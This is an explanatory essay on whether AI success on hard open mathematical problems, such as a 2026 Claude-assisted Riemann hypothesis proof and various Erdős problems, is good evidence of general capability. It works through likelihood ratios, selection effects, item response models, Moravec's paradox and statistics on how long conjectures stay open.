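# Does AI success on hard open problems indicate general capability?

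## The question and the terms it needs

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers along the number line. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and nobody could prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with Claude, the company's AI model, and a day later two organisations that support proof-checking software certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

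Many people concluded from the news that the problem was very hard and that a system able to solve it must be generally capable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew both conclusions. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him calling the proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment", and he went on to predict that such models will automate AI research and speed up work in biology, weapons and economics. The second conclusion is much less secure than the first. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that the ability behind the proof may hardly extend beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

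### From a solved problem to a capable system

The argument from "it solved this problem" to "it is capable in general" is longer than it looks. Written out, it has five steps:

1. The problem was open: nobody had published a solution.
2. It was open because it was hard for people, and not because few people had tried.
3. The system solved it by its own reasoning.
4. What the system used will serve on other problems in the same field.
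5. What it used will also serve outside the field.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A problem may be open and hard, but the system may have taken the decisive idea from a person. Or the system may have reasoned its way to the answer unaided, but with a method that works only on that problem.

The uncertainties also multiply. If, for illustration, each of the five steps has an 80 percent probability of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Whatever the numbers, confidence in the chain cannot exceed confidence in its weakest step. If a step fails, the success is poor evidence of wide capability, but the system may still be widely capable and have happened to solve an easy problem.

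### Open problems, proofs and the checking of proofs

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known published solution. Some open problems are conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not been able to prove, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can settle a conjecture with a proof, which is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement, or with a counterexample, which is a case where the statement fails. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cases.

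The difference between a proof and a counterexample somewhat affects how much a success indicates about general capability, because computers can search for certain kinds of counterexample by trial and scoring. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes systems in which a model proposes candidates and a program scores them, and observes that these systems work best when the goal is a computable number. General proofs have no such score to improve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

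Mathematicians traditionally write proofs in prose, for experts who fill in the small gaps as they read. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. A small piece of code called the kernel checks the argument against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

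The kernel establishes that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. It doesn't establish that this statement is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted on the first reports. For Riemann, this was easy to check because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before there was any proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The match was less certain for OpenAI's October release. A complete Lean certificate came with 42 percent of the results, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed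 that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A checked formal proof shows that a result is correct, but it doesn't establish the further steps from that result to general capability. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what the proof was. The length of the code doesn't measure the difficulty of the problem either. Alpöge's first version had 17 million lines. Five days later, colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same results, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported. By 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, had set out the core of the argument in six pages, according to MeteoWeb's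 *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

### The Erdős problems

Much of the evidence on AI and open problems concerns problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and offered prizes for many of them, from $10 for a minor problem to thousands of dollars for one he thought difficult or important. The problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers until early 2023, when Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on erdosproblems.com. In August 2026, the site listed 565 solved and 652 open problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

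AI companies saw that such a list could serve as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. It is an unusual benchmark because most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory (the mathematics of networks), which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. The problems also range from trivial to profound, so knowing only that an AI system has "solved an Erdős problem" tells us very little about how difficult the problem was.

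The label "open" is not fully reliable here either. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem such a model had resolved on its own. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Similarly, Liu identifies Problem 397 with a question from the Chinese selection test for the 2012 mathematical olympiad. An old solution doesn't change the label until someone notices it, so "open" means only that the keeper of the list doesn't know of a solution.

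Problem 728 seems to have been open, since nobody could find a solution earlier than the one Barreto and Price had by 4 January 2026. But Liu classes it as a minor question that was solved with known methods, so it may have stayed open more because of neglect than difficulty. Bloom had expected cases like this, and hoped that modern techniques would clear away many of the obscure entries on his list and leave a core of truly hard problems. The Riemann hypothesis has had plenty of attention, which is the best reason to treat it differently from most of Bloom's entries.

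### What did the solving

A special-purpose program does one kind of task. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* treats such game-playing programs as the forerunners of today's mathematical systems. In 1996 a special-purpose mathematics program called EQP used exhaustive search through symbols to settle an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. Success by such a program cannot show general capability, however hard the problem, because the program cannot attempt other kinds of work. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, and it will attempt a question on almost any subject. It might do badly outside mathematics, but its ability there can be tested.

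In practice, the model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that calls the model many times, stores its partial results and sends its drafts back to it for checking. A harness can make a large difference. Liu reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for an algebra problem, while Rethlas, a harness running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped build several such harnesses and selected the cases, so the comparison illustrates the effect but does not measure it. Still, "the system" that solved a problem often includes software designed for mathematics, and other fields may have no equivalent.

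An autonomous solution is one that an AI system finds without mathematical guidance from a person during the attempt. The Riemann proof does not qualify because, according to International Business Times, Alpöge says he directed the work toward a promising approach. He says Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of the subject. Anyone who wants to infer something about Claude alone has to decide how to divide the credit between them, and the right division is not obvious.

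The definition also leaves some cases hard to classify. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem once they told it that the answer was unknown, so they worded their requests to make the problem seem easier than it was. This wording gave no mathematical help, and the solutions can count as autonomous, but they depended on people who had learned how to ask. People can also help before any attempt begins. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, stresses that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

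Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or most of it, in a model's training data or in material the model can look up. A solution to Problem 397, for example, had existed since 2012. In such cases, a model might produce a correct proof by reasoning or by recall, and the proof itself usually won't show which. Contamination can also affect problems that are still open. Liu records that after OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, researchers in one of the fields raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

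### From one success to other work

A list of successes does not give a success rate without the denominator, which is the full set of problems the system attempted. Live Science gives an example from October 2024, when news spread that an AI model from Meta had solved a century-old problem about the stability of changing systems such as pendulums. The model had found the required function for 10.1 percent of a set of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1 percent for earlier algorithms. This was real progress, but not what most readers of the headline would have pictured. OpenAI's 372 results of October 2026 came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9 percent even if every result is correct. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best results prove that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but it is hard to tell from them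 how common such results are among problems of interest. Epoch AI built a set of open problems partly to provide that denominator.

Whether a method will work on other problems depends on what kind of method it is. As of July 2026, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques and had not developed new theory. Many mathematicians had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis would require new theory. According to Hindustan Times, James Maynard of Oxford thought in the days after the announcement that it was too early to tell how far the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how far it used existing techniques. If existing techniques were enough, that would lower the estimate of the problem's difficulty more than the estimate of the system's capability, because a wide command of existing techniques is also useful on other problems.

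General capability is the ability to do well on many different kinds of task, including kinds the system was not specially built or trained for. Breadth, its observable counterpart, is the number and variety of domains in which a system reaches a stated level. Variety matters as much as number, because a system that proves theorems in ten branches of mathematics is broad by mathematicians' standards but may have shown only one kind of ability.

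Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, made this point when Elon Musk took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported LeCun's reply that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is evidence against the claim that AI does everything well, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that Claude would be good at law or biology, which don't involve driving.

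The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at length. He holds that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. Much of the disagreement is about the condition that results can be definitely tested. In mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject a proof within hours. Plenty of useful work has no comparable test, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about performance on that work until someone measures both.

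### July 2025 to December 2026

The events behind the debate took less than a year and a half. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The first AI solutions to minor Erdős problems came in January 2026, and in May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but for a version with an added outside force, not the version that carries a million-dollar prize. In October, it released several hundred results. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a proof for the prize version of Navier–Stokes, which nobody had independently checked when Liu wrote later that month.

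### Why forecasters care

People who forecast AI progress look for milestones, recognisable events that are useful only if they predict other abilities. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Miners could rely on the canary because they knew that gas that killed the bird would kill them too. People disagree about whether an AI's proof of a mathematical theorem similarly indicates that it has other abilities.

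The proof surprised forecasters. The forecast date on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as late as July, though thezvi cautions that many participants do not keep their forecasts up to date. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem (one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute) would be solved by the end of the year. In August, Howlett (2026) could still write in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis and had only made progress on a related question.

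Within a week of the news, traders raised the odds of a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. P versus NP is a Millennium problem about the limits of efficient computation. Their revision assumes only that success on one mathematical problem carries over to another. Revising a forecast about drug discovery or automated AI research on the same news also requires assuming that success carries over to work outside mathematics. The system may have been stronger than forecasters believed, or the problem may have been easier, and these two explanations call for different revisions.

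## What a solved problem can show in principle

How much a solved problem reveals about a system depends on what other kinds of system could have solved it. Two hypotheses are enough to start with. Under the first, G, the system is broadly capable. Under the second, N, it is strong only in this kind of task. The success favours G to the extent that a broadly capable system was more likely to achieve it:

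P(solve | G) / P(solve | N)

Here P(solve | G) is the probability of a solution if G is true. Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a person multiplies the odds they gave G beforehand by this ratio.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a broadly capable system had a 0.6 chance of solving the problem and a narrow one had a 0.01 chance. The broadly capable system would be 60 times as likely to solve it. After a success, someone who had thought the system 20 percent likely to be broadly capable (odds of 1 to 4) should think it about 94 percent likely (15 to 1). If the narrow system's chance were 0.5, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the same person should move from 20 percent to about 23. In the first example, a failure would have lowered the 20 percent to about 9, because the broadly capable system had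 a 0.4 chance of failing and the narrow one had a 0.99 chance.

The formula has no term for how hard the problem was for people. That difficulty strengthens the evidence for general capability only if it reduces a narrow system's chance of success by a larger factor than a broad system's. If the broad system had a 0.006 chance of solving a problem and the narrow one 0.005, a solution would be very surprising, but the ratio would be only 1.2. The argument therefore depends mostly on P(solve | N), the probability that a narrow system would solve the problem. That probability is not always tiny, since special-purpose provers have also settled open problems.

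People tend to underestimate P(skill | N), the probability of having a skill without general capability, because they are used to judging other people. Chollet (2019) illustrates this with chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have served for many other things. P(skill | N) is therefore close to zero for a human player. But a chess program may owe its skill to programmers who did the learning for it, in which case its skill is very weak evidence of what else it can do.

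### Successes in several fields

If one success is weak evidence, several successes in different fields ought to be stronger. They are, but often by less than simple multiplication suggests. For two solved problems, A and B, the combined ratio is

[P(A | G) / P(A | N)] × [P(B | A, G) / P(B | A, N)]

The second fraction compares the two systems' chances of solving B once they have solved A. Suppose a broad system has a 0.6 chance of solving each problem, whatever happens on the other, and a narrow system has a 0.1 chance on each. If the narrow system's two chances are also independent, each success contributes a ratio of 6, and the two ratios multiply to 36. But suppose the narrow system solved A with a search method that also suits B's field. Its chance of solving B after solving A might then be 0.5. In that case the second success contributes a ratio of only 1.2, and the product is 7.2.

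A model may do well in two fields for a single reason, such as having practised on machine-checked proofs from both. The main fields of the Erdős problems also have many techniques in common, although mathematicians treat them as different subjects. Model size is another shared cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the common factor researchers extract from many benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size.

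Success on a second problem is the strongest evidence of general capability when a narrow system that could solve the first would probably fail on the second. For example, proving a theorem in graph theory and then diagnosing an unusual illness would be better evidence than proving two theorems.

### One announced success among many attempts

The calculation so far assumes that someone chose the problem before the system tried it, but people usually hear about a problem only after a system has solved it. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems and has an independent 1 percent chance of solving each. On average it would solve 10, and the probability that it would solve none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

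A system with a 1 percent chance of solving each open problem is almost certain to solve at least one if it tries 1,000. So is a system with a 50 percent chance on each, so an announcement that one problem has been solved hardly favours the stronger system over the weaker one. If an outsider had picked a single problem at random beforehand, a solution would have favoured the stronger system by 50 to 1. The same arithmetic holds if 100 laboratories try ten problems each, and readers are misled most when the laboratories announce only their successes.

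Even a full count of attempts and solutions doesn't show how a system's chances of success varied across problems. A thousand problems at 1 percent each give about ten solutions, but so do 20 problems at 50 percent and 980 that the system has no chance of solving. In the second case, the ten solved problems were unusually easy for this system, and solving them is no evidence that it could solve any of the 980. A second attempt at the unsolved problems would help distinguish the two cases. It would produce about ten more solutions in the first case and about five in the second, where the number of new solutions would halve again with each further attempt.

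This kind of selection would be less of a concern if an AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians singled out the problem long before any machine tried it, and few problems have similar standing, so a laboratory would have few chances to succeed on one by luck.

### Problems and solvers on one scale

To get from "it solved this" to "it can solve that", one needs some way of comparing problems with each other. Educational testers have used one for decades. An item response model is a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together from who solved what. (An item is one question on a test.) The simplest version has one parameter for each item, its difficulty b, and sets it against the test-taker's ability θ:

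P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. It is 50 percent when the two are equal, 88 percent when ability is two units above difficulty, and 12 percent when it is two units below.

This model assumes that one number describes a system's ability at everything. If that were true of AI systems, people would be right to infer general capability from success on a hard open problem. A system with an even chance of resolving the Riemann hypothesis would have a better than even chance at any easier task, which would presumably include planning a wedding. But that inference depends on the same assumption, so the model can't justify it.

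Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a similar formula to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, with an extra parameter for how sharply scores rise with ability. They used a single number per model for simplicity and say it cannot capture the model's capabilities. The formula still fits fairly well, accounting for about 71 percent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The errors show some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. But each score is an average over a whole benchmark, and most come from language models that developers built in similar ways, so the good fit doesn't justify predicting from a model's proof of one theorem how well it will do an unrelated job.

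The difficulty of an open problem is also hard to estimate. The model estimates b from the pattern of successes and failures, and everyone who has tried an open problem has failed. The data then give a lower bound on b but no upper bound, because any higher value fits at least as well. Ho and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with the newest benchmarks, on which few models scored well, and they suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks. An open problem's position on the human scale is therefore partly a guess, and the guess is worse if few people have tried the problem.

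### A scale fitted on people, applied to machines

Even an exact scale of how hard problems are for humans might put them in the wrong order for a machine. Test designers call the underlying phenomenon differential item functioning, which occurs when members of two groups have the same overall ability but different chances of answering an item correctly. For example, a wordy arithmetic question may be harder for pupils still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic.

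The following table uses invented numbers. The person and the machine both have an ability of 2, and each would solve an average of 1.5 of the three problems.

| Problem | Difficulty for people | Person's chance | Difficulty for machines | Machine's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpret an unlabelled diagram | 0 | 88% | 4 | 12% |
| B: carry out a standard calculation | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
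| C: check a very long list of cases | 4 | 12% | 0 | 88% |

An observer who sees the machine solve problem C might use the human scale to put its ability at 4. On that scale, a solver with an ability of 4 has a 98 percent chance of solving problem A, but the machine's real chance is 12 percent.

Real tests contain reversals of this kind. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had answered. Each chatbot took the test 20 times. On question 6, which involves incomplete diagrams of solutions, about 92 percent of the students answered correctly, while the chatbots scored 48 percent. On question 17, which applies the conservation of matter to a whole experiment, 48 percent of the students answered correctly, while the chatbots scored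 98 percent.

Raw percentages don't establish differential functioning, because one group may simply be better overall. The researchers therefore modelled each answer as

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂M + β₃(R × M)

where R is the test-taker's score on all the other questions and M is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If β₂ differs from zero, the groups differ on this question even at equal ability, and if β₃ does, the gap changes with ability. The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 on a university entrance exam. As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, though it raised repeated false alarms on a few poor chemistry questions. The reversals look real, but the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six models, and the newer models may have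 seen the questions in training.

Across larger sets of questions, the order of difficulty for people partly matches the order for machines. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems with language models' accuracy on them and found a rank correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly. Difficulty estimated by fitting an item response model to the models' own answers had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews similar work and concludes that models' answers can preserve much of the human order, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests. Single items can differ greatly, as in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), where the sentence pair that was easiest for one neural network was among the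 hardest for people.

Asking AI models to rate how hard problems are doesn't avoid this. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested such ratings and found that the models agreed more with one another than with the students' results. GPT-5's ratings correlated at only 0.34 with real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. A panel of several models would share many of the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

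All these studies used questions with known answers, mostly at school or competition level. They give some reason to think that mathematics problems that are harder for people are, on average, harder for models too. They did not directly measure the difficulty of research problems, and they offer even less support for comparing the difficulty of a theorem with that of a task outside mathematics.

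### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed the largest mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers long before language models existed. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests like an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are bad at it.

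Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives another reason why people misjudge difficulty, which is that they judge a task by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical person. Mathematical research looks hard because that gap is huge, while walking looks easy because the gap is small. Yet a small gap may only mean that evolution has brought nearly everybody close to a very high standard. Erdil predicted that the abstract parts of mathematics and science would be automated relatively early, well before plumbing or car repair. On this view, the fact that only a few people can work on a problem is no reason to think that a machine needs broad abilities to solve it.

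The mathematical part of that forecast has held up well, but this only modestly supports the evolutionary story. Anyone who expected AI to advance fastest where programs can check the answers would have made the same prediction.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is largely an illusion. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers pay little attention to these and focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. A sample of such tasks will show a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists across tasks in general. This is the same selection effect described earlier for single problems, applied to kinds of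 task.

Narayanan distinguishes closed domains, which have fixed rules and quick feedback, from open ones such as law. He and Erdil disagree about whether human difficulty predicts anything, but both accounts make a proved theorem weaker evidence of general capability. If abstract reasoning is easy to build, or if closed domains are easy to master, then a system that is strong only in mathematics had a fair chance of proving the theorem. That raises P(solve | N) and lowers the likelihood ratio.

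### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's objection applies beyond chess. He separates skill, or how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently it acquires new skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, the knowledge its makers built in (its priors) and its experience. He argues that with unlimited priors or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it adapt well to anything new.

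Two systems could prove the same theorem after one had practised on ten million proofs in neighbouring fields and the other on a thousand. They would be equally skilled at this theorem, but by Chollet's standard the second would be far more intelligent. The proof alone would not reveal the difference. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless that task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

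Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all we intuitively mean by intelligence, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the concept of intelligence from AI evaluation. They compare models' scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, with their scores on LMArena, which reflect human preferences, and find that doing better on one doesn't necessarily mean doing better on the other. They propose measuring generality directly, as a system's average performance over a defined population of tasks.

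How a system acquired its skill matters a lot for forecasting how it will do in other fields, even if it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a theorem proved. An inefficient learner can become excellent where practice material is plentiful and still be poor where it is scarce, so its success in mathematics would be a bad guide to its performance in fields with few examples to learn from.

Dhar and colleagues also warn against relying on the average alone. Two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and call a system more general if its successes are concentrated at the easy end and then drop off sharply. A system that proved famous theorems but failed at simple tasks would score poorly, which seems right. But their formula is flawed because it measures how widely successes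 spread along the difficulty scale, so a system that solves everything up to level 10 counts as less general than one that solves everything up to level 2. The method also needs a difficulty scale that suits the machine.

### Would varied research problems force general methods?

A good reply to Chollet is that open research problems differ from one another, and nobody can tailor a method to a solution that isn't known yet. A chess program can win with a method made for chess, but if research problems vary enough, specialized methods should eventually fail, and anything that solved them all would have to be general.

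Chollet wants tests in which neither the system nor its developers have seen the task before. An open problem meets half of that requirement, because developers cannot build in an answer that nobody knows. But they do know the type of task, so they can train a model on many proofs, connect it to a proof checker and write a harness for mathematics. Chollet holds that adding more tasks to a set that developers know in advance doesn't turn a test of skill into a test of general ability. A public list of open problems is such a set, except that developers don't know the answers.

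Learning theory gives the reply some support. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing a system on n tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about its performance on unseen tasks by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would make it about ten times tighter. But the guarantee holds only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of the population that the unseen tasks come from. The results of a hundred attempts at randomly chosen combinatorics problems would be good evidence of how the system will do on the next one, but the theorem would not support any conclusion about contract law. Nor would it apply to a hundred announced successes in combinatorics, because those are not a fair sample of the field's problems.

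The reply looks both stronger and more limited if N is split in two. Let T be a system with one special trick, and let C be a system that is good at any problem with a precise statement and a checkable answer but poor at other work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that T has a 0.1 chance of solving each of ten varied problems, while C and G each have a 0.5 chance, all independent. If the system solves all ten, the evidence favours G over T by 5¹⁰ to one, or nearly ten million to one. The ratio between G and C is exactly 1, because both were equally likely to solve the problems, and proving another thousand theorems would not change it.

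C is a strong hypothesis, close to Yudkowsky's claim about everything that one can definitely test. A system that fits C could transform software engineering, but it would still fall short of general capability.

Defenders of the reply can argue that systems like C would be rare, because training on varied mathematics tends to produce reasoning that works everywhere. They may be right, but their claim is about how likely G and C are before anyone looks at the theorems, so proving more theorems would not test it. Researchers could test it with tasks that have no checkable answer. If G had a 0.5 chance of doing such a task well and C had a 0.1 chance, one success would favour G over C by 5 to 1.

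## How long a problem has been open

Failed attempts put no upper limit on an open problem's difficulty, so people judging the significance of an AI success rely on a difficulty proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for difficulty. News reports often give the number of years since the problem was posed, though this number grows even if nobody works on the problem. An 80-year-old problem sounds much harder than a six-year-old one, and if it is, a narrow system was less likely to solve it.

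### Two studies of waiting times

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, recorded when people had posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. Averaging the waits of the resolved conjectures would have given too low a figure, because it would have left out those still open. As Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, explains, the group instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for cases whose outcome is not yet known:

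S(t) = product, over all ages tᵢ up to t, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of conjectures still open t years after being posed. For each age tᵢ at which mathematicians resolved a conjecture, nᵢ is the number in the data still open just before that age, and dᵢ is the number they resolved at that age. A conjecture still open after 40 years counts as unresolved at every age up to 40, then drops out of the calculation.

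An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. On this curve, half the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. The fit omits the last point, at 750 years, because the estimated share there is zero, which the spreadsheet function could not handle.

Hisano and Sornette had asked the same question in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They were responding to a New Scientist article that used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. Critics objected that the article ignored unsolved problems and the growth in the number of mathematicians. Hisano and Sornette found usable dates for 144 of the roughly 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list. Of these 144, 60 were resolved and 84 were still open in January 2012.

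Hisano and Sornette mainly corrected for growth in the number of new conjectures, which rose by about 2 percent a year, enough to triple every 55 years. A conjecture that took 150 years to prove must date from a time when people posed far fewer of them, so long waits are rare in the data even if many of today's conjectures will take that long. Hisano and Sornette simulated conjectures appearing at this growing pace and tried four distributions of waiting time. The differences in fit were not significant, so they chose the simplest, an exponential with a rate of 1 percent a year. They concluded only that they could not reject this model, because the data were too sparse and the growth made the true distribution hard to see.

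Both studies mention a figure of about 100 years, but for Bergal it is a rounded half-life and for Hisano and Sornette it is the mean wait. In the same units, the two fits are further apart:

| | Bergal | Hisano and Sornette |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rate per year | 0.6% | 1% |
| Half-life | 117 years | 69 years |
| Mean wait | 169 years | 100 years |
| Share still open after 167 years | 37% | 19% |

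The last row uses the age of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge announced his proof. Under either fit, a conjecture no harder than the others on the list had a fair chance of staying open that long. The age of the Riemann hypothesis alone is therefore weak evidence that it was exceptionally hard.

### What a constant rate implies

If every conjecture had the same constant solution rate λ, the share still open after t years would follow an exponential curve, e^(−λt). At a rate of 1 percent a year, about 368 of 1,000 conjectures would remain open after 100 years and about 135 after 200. Each of those 135 would have the same chance of being solved in the coming year as a newly posed conjecture, so the number of years a problem had been open would carry no information about its difficulty.

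This property is easy to overlook in forecasting. Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41 percent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024, using their fitted rate and growth in the number of mathematicians. A constant rate of 1 percent a year gives the same 41 percent for the period from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But when they wrote, the problem was still unsolved and only 12 years of that period remained, for which the constant rate gives about 11 percent.

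### Effort instead of years

Problems do of course differ in difficulty, and then survival is informative. But what matters is how much work a problem has survived. Suppose each problem has its own solution rate λ, roughly the chance that one more expert-year of work solves it. Before anyone has tried the problem, λ is unknown, and a gamma distribution can represent the uncertainty. This is a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with two parameters a and b and a mean of a/b. A problem with rate λ survives E expert-years of work with probability e^(−λE). Bayes' rule multiplies the gamma curve by this probability:

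λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × e^(−λE) = λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+E)λ)

The result is another gamma curve, with b + E in place of b, so the expected rate for a problem that has survived effort E is

a / (b + E)

This example uses a = 1 and b = 10 expert-years, chosen only for illustration. A forgotten problem is 80 years old, but people have spent only 0.1 expert-years on it, so its expected rate is 1/10.1, or about 0.099. A second problem is six years old, and people have spent 100 expert-years on it, so its expected rate is 1/110, or about 0.009. Ten more expert-years would have a 50 percent chance of solving the old problem and an 8 percent chance of solving the young one. The formula does not include age, which matters only as a rough guide to E.

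The parameter b sets how much failed work it takes to lower the expected rate appreciably. The old problem's rate is 11 times the young one's with b = 10, but it would be 92 times with b = 1 and only 1.1 times with b = 1,000. If research problems typically need thousands of expert-years, 100 expert-years of failed work is only weak evidence that a problem is hard. The formula also treats every expert-year as equally informative, but mathematicians may repeat approaches that have already failed.

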